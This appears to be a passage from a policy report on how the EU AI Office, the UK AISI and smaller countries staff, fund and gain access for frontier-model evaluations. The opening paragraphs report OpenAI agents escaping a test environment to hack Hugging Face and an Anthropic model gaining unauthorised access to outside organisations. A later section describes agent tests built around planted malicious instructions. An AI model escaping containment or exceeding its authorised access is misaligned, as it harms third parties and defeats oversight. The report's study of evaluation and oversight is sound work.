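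The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. OpenAI agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents but the Office found them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

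Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the rules apply to models that escape a testing environment. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption if the model was already on sale. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) identifies one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as Sol, the company's flagship.

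In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's notices up to late November mention requests for information, but no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine. This pace is not unusually slow. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, but none of its early cases with those powers led to a fine in the first year. The team working on those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

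Some of the obstacles are political. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Commissioners might hesitate to fine an American AI developer even if their evaluators found clear evidence against it.

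### How many people work on enforcement

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, had asked about the office's technical capacity after news of Anthropic's Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

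| Date | All AI Office staff | Staff on safety or the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act |
| May 2025 | 100 | not published |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | not published |
| June 2026 | over 140 | over 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in safety, 34 in regulation and compliance |

The first row comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), and the July figures come from a Commission official who spoke to Soares. Stan put the safety unit at 36 people that same week. A few people may have left over the summer, or Virkkunen's figure may have included trainees or staff on loan. If "most" of 38 people have technical backgrounds, the unit has at least 20 technical staff. AISI therefore has between two and a half and five times as many, not counting any technical staff in the AI Office's other units.

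Only half of the AI Office works on enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists two enforcement units alongside others for robotics, health, innovation and "societal good". The enforcement workload is also growing, because the Office now supervises many AI products whose makers built the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 more people for this and related work. From autumn 2025 to July 2026, total staff rose by only about 20.

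Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people working on the rules. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The number of staff the Office needs depends on how many companies it tries to watch closely. The safety unit's 38 people would provide little more than one person per company if divided among 30 providers, but about six per company if concentrated on six frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

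### The July 2026 recruitment call

The Commission hopes to add about 40 contract staff in 2027, if the EU's budget allows. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two enforcement units at the start of August, so 40 recruits would bring the total to about 111. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four kinds of post. Group IV is the highest EU grade for contract staff.

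| Post | Grade | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Group IV | Building and running evaluations, investigating breaches |
| Legal officer | Group IV | Investigations and legal advice |
| Operations specialist | Group IV | Tracking companies' replies, managing contracts |
| Paralegal | Group III | Legal research and case files |

The call does not divide the 40 posts among the four profiles, so it is unclear how many would go to people who can test a model. Technology specialists could also come from fields as different as model evaluation, computing hardware and forecasting.

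Each contract lasts one year at first, and the Commission can extend it up to six years in total. A specialist might therefore have to leave a permanent job and move to Brussels for a single guaranteed year. If the Office filled every post in 2027 and everyone stayed as long as possible, all 40 contracts would run out in 2033. The Office would then have to find these people other posts or lose much of what they had learned.

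The call's list of main contract terms omits pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that AI Office adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The top of that range is about 38% below AISI's highest rate for ordinary technical staff, £145,000 (about $195,000).

Tax narrows that gap. After income tax and National Insurance, someone earning £145,000 in Britain keeps about £89,000, or $119,000, before pension contributions. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, usually at a lower rate. If that tax took a fifth of a $120,000 salary, the employee would keep $96,000, about 19% less than the AISI researcher. Low pay seriously handicaps the AI Office when it competes with OpenAI, but it explains less of the difference between the AI Office and AISI.

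### Why hiring has been slow

Hiring at the AI Office takes several months. Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applicants for the 2027 posts must register in a central EU database, express interest separately, and may then have to pass multiple-choice tests before an interview. AISI, by contrast, obtained exceptions from open competition for some of its posts.

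Applicants to the AI Office must also be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. A British or Indian researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind could join AISI but not apply for one of these posts. Transformer describes informal pressure to balance recruits among the 27 member states. In a team of 40, that could mean passing over a better evaluator because the team already has several people from the same country.

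Siddhi Pal of Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. That claim is hard to reconcile with Zeki's count of more than 67,000 leading AI authors and inventors in Germany and France, even though some of them are foreigners, but it may well be true of people with frontier experience. Pal also said that many of the best European specialists prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

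### Two senior posts that stayed empty

When the AI Office opened in mid-2024, it had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, would run the safety unit. He did not take the post, which stayed vacant for about 18 months until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes him as having two decades of experience in digital policy.

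The scientific adviser took even longer to find. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission was very unlikely to already employ a suitable AI scientist, and warned that without a well-qualified adviser the Office would struggle to attract other technical staff. AISI's early hiring supports that argument, since it used the names of Irving and other senior researchers to attract recruits.

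The Commission advertised the adviser's post in November 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had not chosen anyone by May 2025. Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reported that month that the Commission preferred a European. Officials had reason to be careful about nationality. In 2023 they had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from France's president. Given the number of applicants, the delay in choosing an adviser came from slow selection or a shortage of candidates who were both qualified and acceptable, rather than from a lack of interest.

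In summer 2026, about two years after the Office opened, Alessandro Abate became its lead scientific adviser. He works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random, which includes checking mathematically that such a system stays within set limits, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He supports the Office's work on testing and evaluation. Both senior posts were vacant when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

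Despite these delays, the Office attracted some experienced people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner, the first member of the safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, so public bodies are competing for the same small group. Moves between these bodies keep skills in public service, but only recruits from outside government, such as Möller, increase the number of evaluators working for European governments.

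### The scientific panel and outside evaluators

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to two-year terms. Their experience includes frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* explains that the panel advises on evaluation methods and on which models count as posing a systemic risk. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which is enough to justify an evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

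Panel members contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. This work suits part-time advisers, because writing a good question takes expertise but little time. But if each of the 60 members gave the Office two days a month, together they would do only as much work as about six full-time employees. In late November, members were still deciding what to work on first.

The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. An employee who reports that a developer concealed a failed safety test could save evaluators weeks of searching, but the Office would still need staff who understand the report well enough to request the right documents.

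The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out a full evaluation. Christoph warns that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some qualified evaluators, such as AISI's partner ARC Evals, have also worked for the developers. The AI Office therefore has to check contractors' interests as carefully as those of its own staff.

The Office's staff must also know what to ask contractors to test and report. Suppose the Office pays a contractor to measure a model's hacking ability, and the contract doesn't mention token limits. AISI's cyber tests showed that a low limit can make a model look much less capable than it is. The contractor's report could be accurate, but an official who didn't know to ask about the limit could badly underestimate the danger.

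The contract should also specify the type of attacker, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the developer must switch off its safeguards. When the results arrive, someone at the Office has to read a sample of the transcripts, rerun some of the tasks and consider whether a better prompt would have let the model complete a task it failed. Only people who have run evaluations themselves are likely to do this well.

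Two or three such people for each of four areas (cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) would make a team of eight to twelve. A unit of 38 could probably support that many, and contractors could supply most of the remaining labour. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, so the team would also have to defend its methods against the developer's engineers, who know the model better.

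### The AI Office and AISI compared

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Most of a safety unit of 38, plus any in other units |
| Nationality for technical posts | Almost any | EU citizens |
| Powers over developers | None | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
| What it has obtained | Unreleased models, by agreement | Formal requests sent to over 30 providers; replies mostly unpublished |
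| What it publishes | Test results for named models | Mainly rules, guidance and enforcement notices |

Funding accounts for some of the difference in staff. Transformer reports that AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. AISI also started hiring a year earlier and could focus on frontier models, while the AI Office had to prepare rules for a much wider range of AI.

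AISI is clearly ahead in testing, but the AI Office can do more when a company is reluctant to explain itself. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, the Office could reject the companies' voluntary accounts as incomplete and formally demand better ones, whereas AISI could only have asked again.

The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear whether expertise or law limits it more. Its first compulsory evaluation will provide better evidence. If a developer gives full access and the Office misses a weakness that AISI finds in the same model, the Office probably needs better evaluators. If the developer successfully disputes the Office's right to test the model, or commissioners refuse to act on a clear finding, hiring more evaluators would not solve the problem.

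## Getting access to models that developers or Washington can withhold

AISI had one of the strongest technical teams of any government in 2026, but between April and October it gained, lost and regained early access to American models. It lost access because Anthropic and the White House had become less willing to share, even though its testers were about as good in September as they had been in April.

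### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

Access to a model can mean anything from a customer account to a full copy of its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The table lists four levels of access. Its last column is inferred from what each level allows testers to do.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send the same requests as any customer | What an ordinary user can get from the product |
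| Version without safeguards | Ask for dangerous work without triggering filters | Whether the model has a dangerous ability |
| Internal records | Read test logs, incident reports and training records | Whether the developer's evidence supports its safety claims |
| Model weights | Run, retrain and look inside the model | What a thief or hostile user could turn it into |

If a public model refuses to plan an attack on a bank's network, evaluators can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. Tests through the public interface can therefore reveal a dangerous ability but can rarely rule one out.

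Testing a version without safeguards removes much of this doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI's July tests of Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards the company puts on general-release models. Such tests cannot show how well those safeguards work, so evaluators also need the version that customers will use.

Internal records cover what no test of the finished model can reveal, such as how a company uses a new model in its own research before release. The developer may still control what the public learns from them. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s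 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A government that sees the full records can act on them privately, but outsiders can't check its judgement.

Evaluators who have a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, or study its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Holding the weights also makes evaluators a target for spies. A small institute might do better to run such experiments on the developer's machines than to store a copy it can't protect.

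Timing matters at every level of access, because testers who find a weakness a month before release can ask the developer to fix it first, while a month after release attackers may already be using it.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for public release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company shared it with 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their systems. The US government and AISI also had access. Most other governments could not test the model, because it had no public interface.

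European officials had to negotiate for access because the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act, so it depended on the companies' consent as much as AISI did. By early June the EU said that Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI had decided to let the Commission use its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. An offer of access could mean anything from a few supervised sessions to a version without safeguards. Anthropic reportedly promised the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, a briefing, in which officials would learn what the company had found but could not try the model themselves.

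At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. In an October analysis, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

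Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A ban based on nationality could affect a British evaluator working in San Francisco as well as one in London. The ban did not shut AISI out for long, since the institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations but not to AISI. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It is unclear from its statement whether Anthropic chose to exclude AISI or was following official advice.

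### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September.

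The two companies had also launched new models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and says the request covered them. AISI could still test the models the companies were selling to the public, but it would have missed the chance to report weaknesses before the launch and, unless the companies agreed otherwise, to test the models without safeguards.

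The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, this restored AISI's access after 17 days. But AISI had been excluded from Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the disruption lasted more than a month for Anthropic's models. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to.

OpenAI, at least, went on cooperating, since AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards.

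### American security and British dependence

The White House wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern is reasonable for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because each additional organisation with early access is another place from which a model, or a list of the flaws it has found, could leak. AISI's incident in July might have added to American worries, although the official quoted by Politico did not mention it.

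The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that US-first testing had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy did AISI little harm in April, when the institute tested Mythos Preview promptly.

A US-first policy can leave Britain's AISI no time to test a model before its release. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned launch. If British and American testers work in parallel, both have 30 days. If AISI has to wait for an American review that takes all 30 days, it has none unless the developer delays the launch. Some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version of Trump's order that allowed longer for testing, so developers may not want to delay.

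Britain gets some benefit from American tests because British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and a supplier that fixes a flaw usually fixes it for everyone. But American agencies have little reason to check systems that only Britain uses. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Early tests could have helped officials prepare for such attacks.

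In July, before the White House made its request, a British parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could cut off access to important technologies, citing recent American restrictions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee was also concerned about scientists who use AI in their research. If they lose access to a model, an institute can find other work for a few weeks, but a laboratory that has built its experiments around that model may have to stop.

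### Did AISI's expertise help it regain access?

Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and few if any institutes outside the United States have as many technical staff. If even AISI could lose access within weeks, a skilled staff is not enough to secure it. But the dispute does not show that the staff were unimportant, since most governments had no early access to lose, and AISI could resume testing as soon as developers sent it a model.

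It is unclear whether AISI's expertise contributed to the reversal. A Reuters story in the Straits Times linked the change to a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. The White House may have valued AISI's findings, but it may also have finished its own tests, responded to British diplomacy or listened to developers who wanted AISI's help.

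AISI's access to Mythos Preview in April is slightly better evidence that expertise helps. Anthropic gave the model to AISI, which has no legal powers, before offering access to the EU, which was about to gain them. But Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence allies, and AISI had been working with Anthropic since 2023. Any of these advantages could explain the difference.

AISI's technical reputation would be a more plausible explanation if Japan's or Canada's institute lost access at the same time and had to wait longer to get it back. The best evidence would be an account from the American officials who changed the policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cautiously conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

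### What MPs want and what the government has promised

MPs have doubted voluntary access since 2024. Computer Weekly reported that Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers to be effective. In a letter on 4 September 2026, his successor, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked ministers whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

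The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts the lack of a right to model access among its ten gaps. It points out in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The MPs think Britain may need a combination of targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

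A right to test models would fill only part of the gap. The committee also wants controls on how companies use models internally before release, and evidence that models are safe before they launch. An inspector would need internal records to check both. If a law gave AISI access only to a finished model, a developer could comply and still keep secret how it had used that model for the previous three months.

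Someone would also have to enforce the law. The MPs want decisions about acceptable risk to rest with a government accountable to Parliament. If AISI could punish companies, their engineers might tell its researchers less. A separate regulator would avoid that problem but need its own technical staff. The core team of eight to twelve evaluators suggested above for the European AI Office would probably suit a British regulator too, but the regulator would be recruiting from the same small group as AISI. It would need fewer specialists if it could commission tests from AISI, although companies might then treat AISI as part of the regulator anyway.

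On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood repeated the existing policy that current regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also cited AISI's work with its foreign counterparts but did not mention the dispute, although Politico had reported the White House's request four days earlier. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

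By the end of November the government had decided to seek international agreement first and consider a dedicated AI law later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI could hire more evaluators with a share of that money, but it would still have no right to access developers' models.

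Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. They could read internal records and watch how a company uses its newest models, which AISI can't do from London. Placing two people at each of four companies would take eight of AISI's staff, and they would need enough experience to notice what their hosts left out. They would also have to avoid getting too close to the people they worked with every day. Another American ban on sharing models with foreign nationals could exclude them even if they worked in the developer's office.

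### Could a British law bind an American developer?

Parliament can regulate companies that do business in Britain, wherever they have their headquarters. The EU already regulates foreign companies this way through its AI Act. A British access law could make AISI's tests a condition of selling a model in the country, but the law's strength would depend on why the developer or Washington was withholding the model.

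| Situation | What a British law could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wants to sell the model in Britain | Require tests before the British launch | The developer may launch late or stay away |
| The developer limits the model to US organisations | Tie access to the developer's other British sales | The developer may withdraw those products too |
| The US government forbids sharing | Very little | The developer can't obey both governments |
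| A foreign developer publishes the weights | Demand internal records | The developer may have no British staff or sales |

Suppose a developer earns £20 billion a year worldwide, including £800 million in Britain. If Parliament required tests that cost the company £5 million and delayed its British launch by a month, the company would probably comply. It would be less likely to comply if the US government banned it from sharing the model, because defying Britain would put £800 million a year at risk, while breaking American export law could threaten most of its business and expose its managers to prosecution.

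A British law might have helped in September 2026, because the White House had made a request, not an order. OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that they had a legal duty to give AISI access. The White House could then have issued an order, but that would have meant confronting an ally more openly. A British law could have done little about the June export controls, because they were already binding.

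Britain has more influence over London-based Google DeepMind. Inspectors could visit its offices and question its engineers without permission from abroad. But if the law applied much more strictly to DeepMind than to its competitors, the company would have a reason to move its most sensitive work to the United States. Britain could then lose some of the specialists from whom AISI recruits.

Blocking British sales also wouldn't stop a criminal in another country from using the model against a British hospital. If Parliament delayed a launch in Britain until AISI had finished testing the model, the developer could still sell it everywhere else. AISI would learn about the danger early enough to protect British customers from a faulty product, but perhaps too late to warn anyone about attackers already using it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal for an international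 convention addresses this weakness better than a national law could, provided the United States joins.

### Testing models that anyone can obtain

An institute without early access can still test public models. It can look for weaknesses in their safeguards, as criminals would, and measure how well the models do ordinary work. Even these tests are easier with the developer's permission, because developers may close the accounts of users who keep asking for dangerous material. The institute cannot test models such as Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations can use.

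Open-weight models allow much deeper tests, because evaluators have the weights and can repeat experiments for as long as they like. The results are also useful in their own right. *Guardrails for growth* warns that models developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy, and a middle power that buys or depends on such models has good reason to test them, whatever its access to American models.

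They are a poorer substitute for the newest closed models. Suppose the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, the best closed models could complete tasks between 1.7 and 2.6 times as long:

2^(4/5) ≈ 1.7 and 2^(7/5) ≈ 2.6

If an open-weight model can reliably do five hours of expert work, the best closed model could do roughly 9 to 13 hours. AISI's tests with larger token budgets suggest that the doubling time for recent models is closer to three months. At that rate, the closed model could manage tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long as the open model's, or about 13 to 25 hours.

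Even a modest difference in capability between models can determine whether an attack succeeds. An institute that could test only models no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no evidence that AI could break into a network like Zero Energy.

Because of the same lag, early access to closed models gives governments more warning. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model a month before release, and open-weight models catch up four to seven months after release, the government has five to eight months to prepare. If AISI has to wait for the public version, the government has four to seven months at most, and less if safeguards hide the ability. If the company never releases the model publicly, an institute without access may first see the ability in an open-weight model, when anyone can already use it.

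Some useful work does not depend on unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, so that certified British firms could do more of the work. They also want it to consider research on verification and on identifying and tracing AI agents. An institute could develop much of this with open-weight models, which would also keep its staff in practice. It should also keep private tests ready to run, because after the next reversal in Washington it might have only a few days with a model before release.

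## Options for countries that cannot build a large institute

When Canada created its AI safety institute, it committed C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget. Many middle powers will have no more than that to spend, and some will have much less, so they have to decide which tests to run themselves and which results they can get from someone else.

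### How nine countries have organised testing

The table covers bodies in eight middle powers and Kenya. They don't publish comparable headcounts, so the staff column counts the authors each country had on a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) estimated those numbers and recorded what each country did in the three joint tests that an international network of institutes has published. A dash means no confirmed official figure.

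| Country | Start | Staff (authors on 2025 test) | Budget | Legal power over developers | Joint tests where it ran models | Joint tests with a recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | 9 | C$50m over five years | None known | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | February 2024 | 3 | – | None known | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | 12 | – | None known | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 7 | – | None known | 1 | 2 |
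| India | January 2025 | – | – | None known | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | Still being set up in May 2026 | 14 | – | None known | 2 | 2 |
| France | January 2025 | 6 | – | None known | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | August 2026 | – | Not settled | None, by design | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | In the network since 2024 | 4 | – | None known | 0 | 2 |

The first joint test and the language part of the second used open-weight models, so running a model in a joint test does not show that its developer gives the country early access. Brazil has also set up an institute, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but there are no confirmed figures for its staff or budget.

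A government can start testing before it opens an institute. Australia took part in the joint tests by drawing on existing researchers, including some at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. It had more authors than any other country, although the Australian Government (2026) described its institute as "currently being established" ten months after the test.

France and Canada also rely on existing organisations. France's institute has no separate legal identity and combines four bodies that work on cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). Canada's safety institute is an office inside the industry ministry. It funds research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and works with three national AI institutes, Amii, Mila and Vector. *National AI institutes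 get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that those three and the safety institute will share more than C$200 million in new money. This approach gives a government experienced researchers quickly, but they are employed by other organisations, so an official who needs a model tested within two weeks may not be able to take a professor off another project.

On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to create an institute, and it announced the launch on 31 August. The institute began as a "virtual" one in Berlin, using people and resources from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that developers may hesitate to share secrets with an institute housed inside agencies that could use the information against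 them. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings about risks. A smaller country could find this harder, because its only AI engineers may work for a regulator.

German law also normally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a government-owned company, like Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, which can make exceptions to that rule. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) wants a similar exemption. Proposals for the institute's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, so Germany's institute may end up close to AISI's size. A country that can afford only 15 people needs the pay exemption even more, because it would lose a larger share of its team if one appointment failed.

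### The international network and its joint tests

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

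| Date | Leaders | What they tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | One open-weight model on three benchmarks | 14 on one benchmark |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Safeguards of two open-weight models, and hacking | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | How agents handle fraud and private data, and hacking | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |

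All ten members of the network had a recorded role in the February 2025 joint test, and all but the United States took part in the July test. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by October 2026. The network has kept working on methods and published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026.

In the first test, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second test used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to check whether two models would help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Results in other languages were mostly a little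 worse than in English, by up to about 15 points. But on privacy, both models did better in at least one other language than in English.

In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry could therefore improve safety more by choosing the right model than by making its staff use English. It would not have learned this from a test in English alone.

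Translating a test does not always make it suitable for another country. In one prompt, copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* counted as a copyright violation, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so a model that correctly applied Canadian law could have failed.

The July 2025 test gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks a user asked for something harmful, and in others a harmless job led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Not every failure was dangerous, because agents also failed if they refused or could not finish certain harmless tasks.

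With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Each agent also attempted each task only once per language. The test is therefore good evidence that both agents were unreliable, but weak evidence about which of two languages with similar scores is safer.

Automated scoring was a bigger problem. Two other models judged the agents' work and disagreed with human reviewers on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the automated judges were generally too lenient. If human reviewers passed 23% of an agent's tasks and a judge disagreed on 41%, always by being too lenient, the judge would report a pass rate of 64%. A government without native speakers to check the results could then approve an agent that fails more than three-quarters of its tasks.

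Kenya contributed Kiswahili reviewers and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three tests. The reports do not show whether they chose this role or lacked the means to do more, though Canada's presence suggests that income alone does not explain their role. A country could take part in every joint test and still be unable to repeat one on its own.

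### Four options and what they cost

A government can build a small team, share an institute or staff with other countries, pay outside evaluators, or rely on another country's results. The estimates below use AISI's highest standard pay for technical staff, about £167,000 a year including pension contributions. They leave out computing, payroll taxes and overheads. Salaries would be much lower in many countries.

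| Option | Rough annual cost | Minimum expertise to keep in government |
|---|---|---|
| Small team of 15 | £2.5 million | Two people for each essential skill |
| Institute of 15 shared by five countries | £830,000 per country | Two people, one of whom has run evaluations and one of whom knows national systems |
| Outside evaluators | £330,000, plus at least £167,000 per large test | Two people who have run evaluations |
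| Another country's results | £330,000 | Two people, at least one of whom has run evaluations |

The last three options each include two government employees. One person would be cheaper, but the government would lose all its expertise when that person left. The figure for outside evaluators assumes that a large test takes four specialists three months. A contractor would add overheads and profit on top of that.

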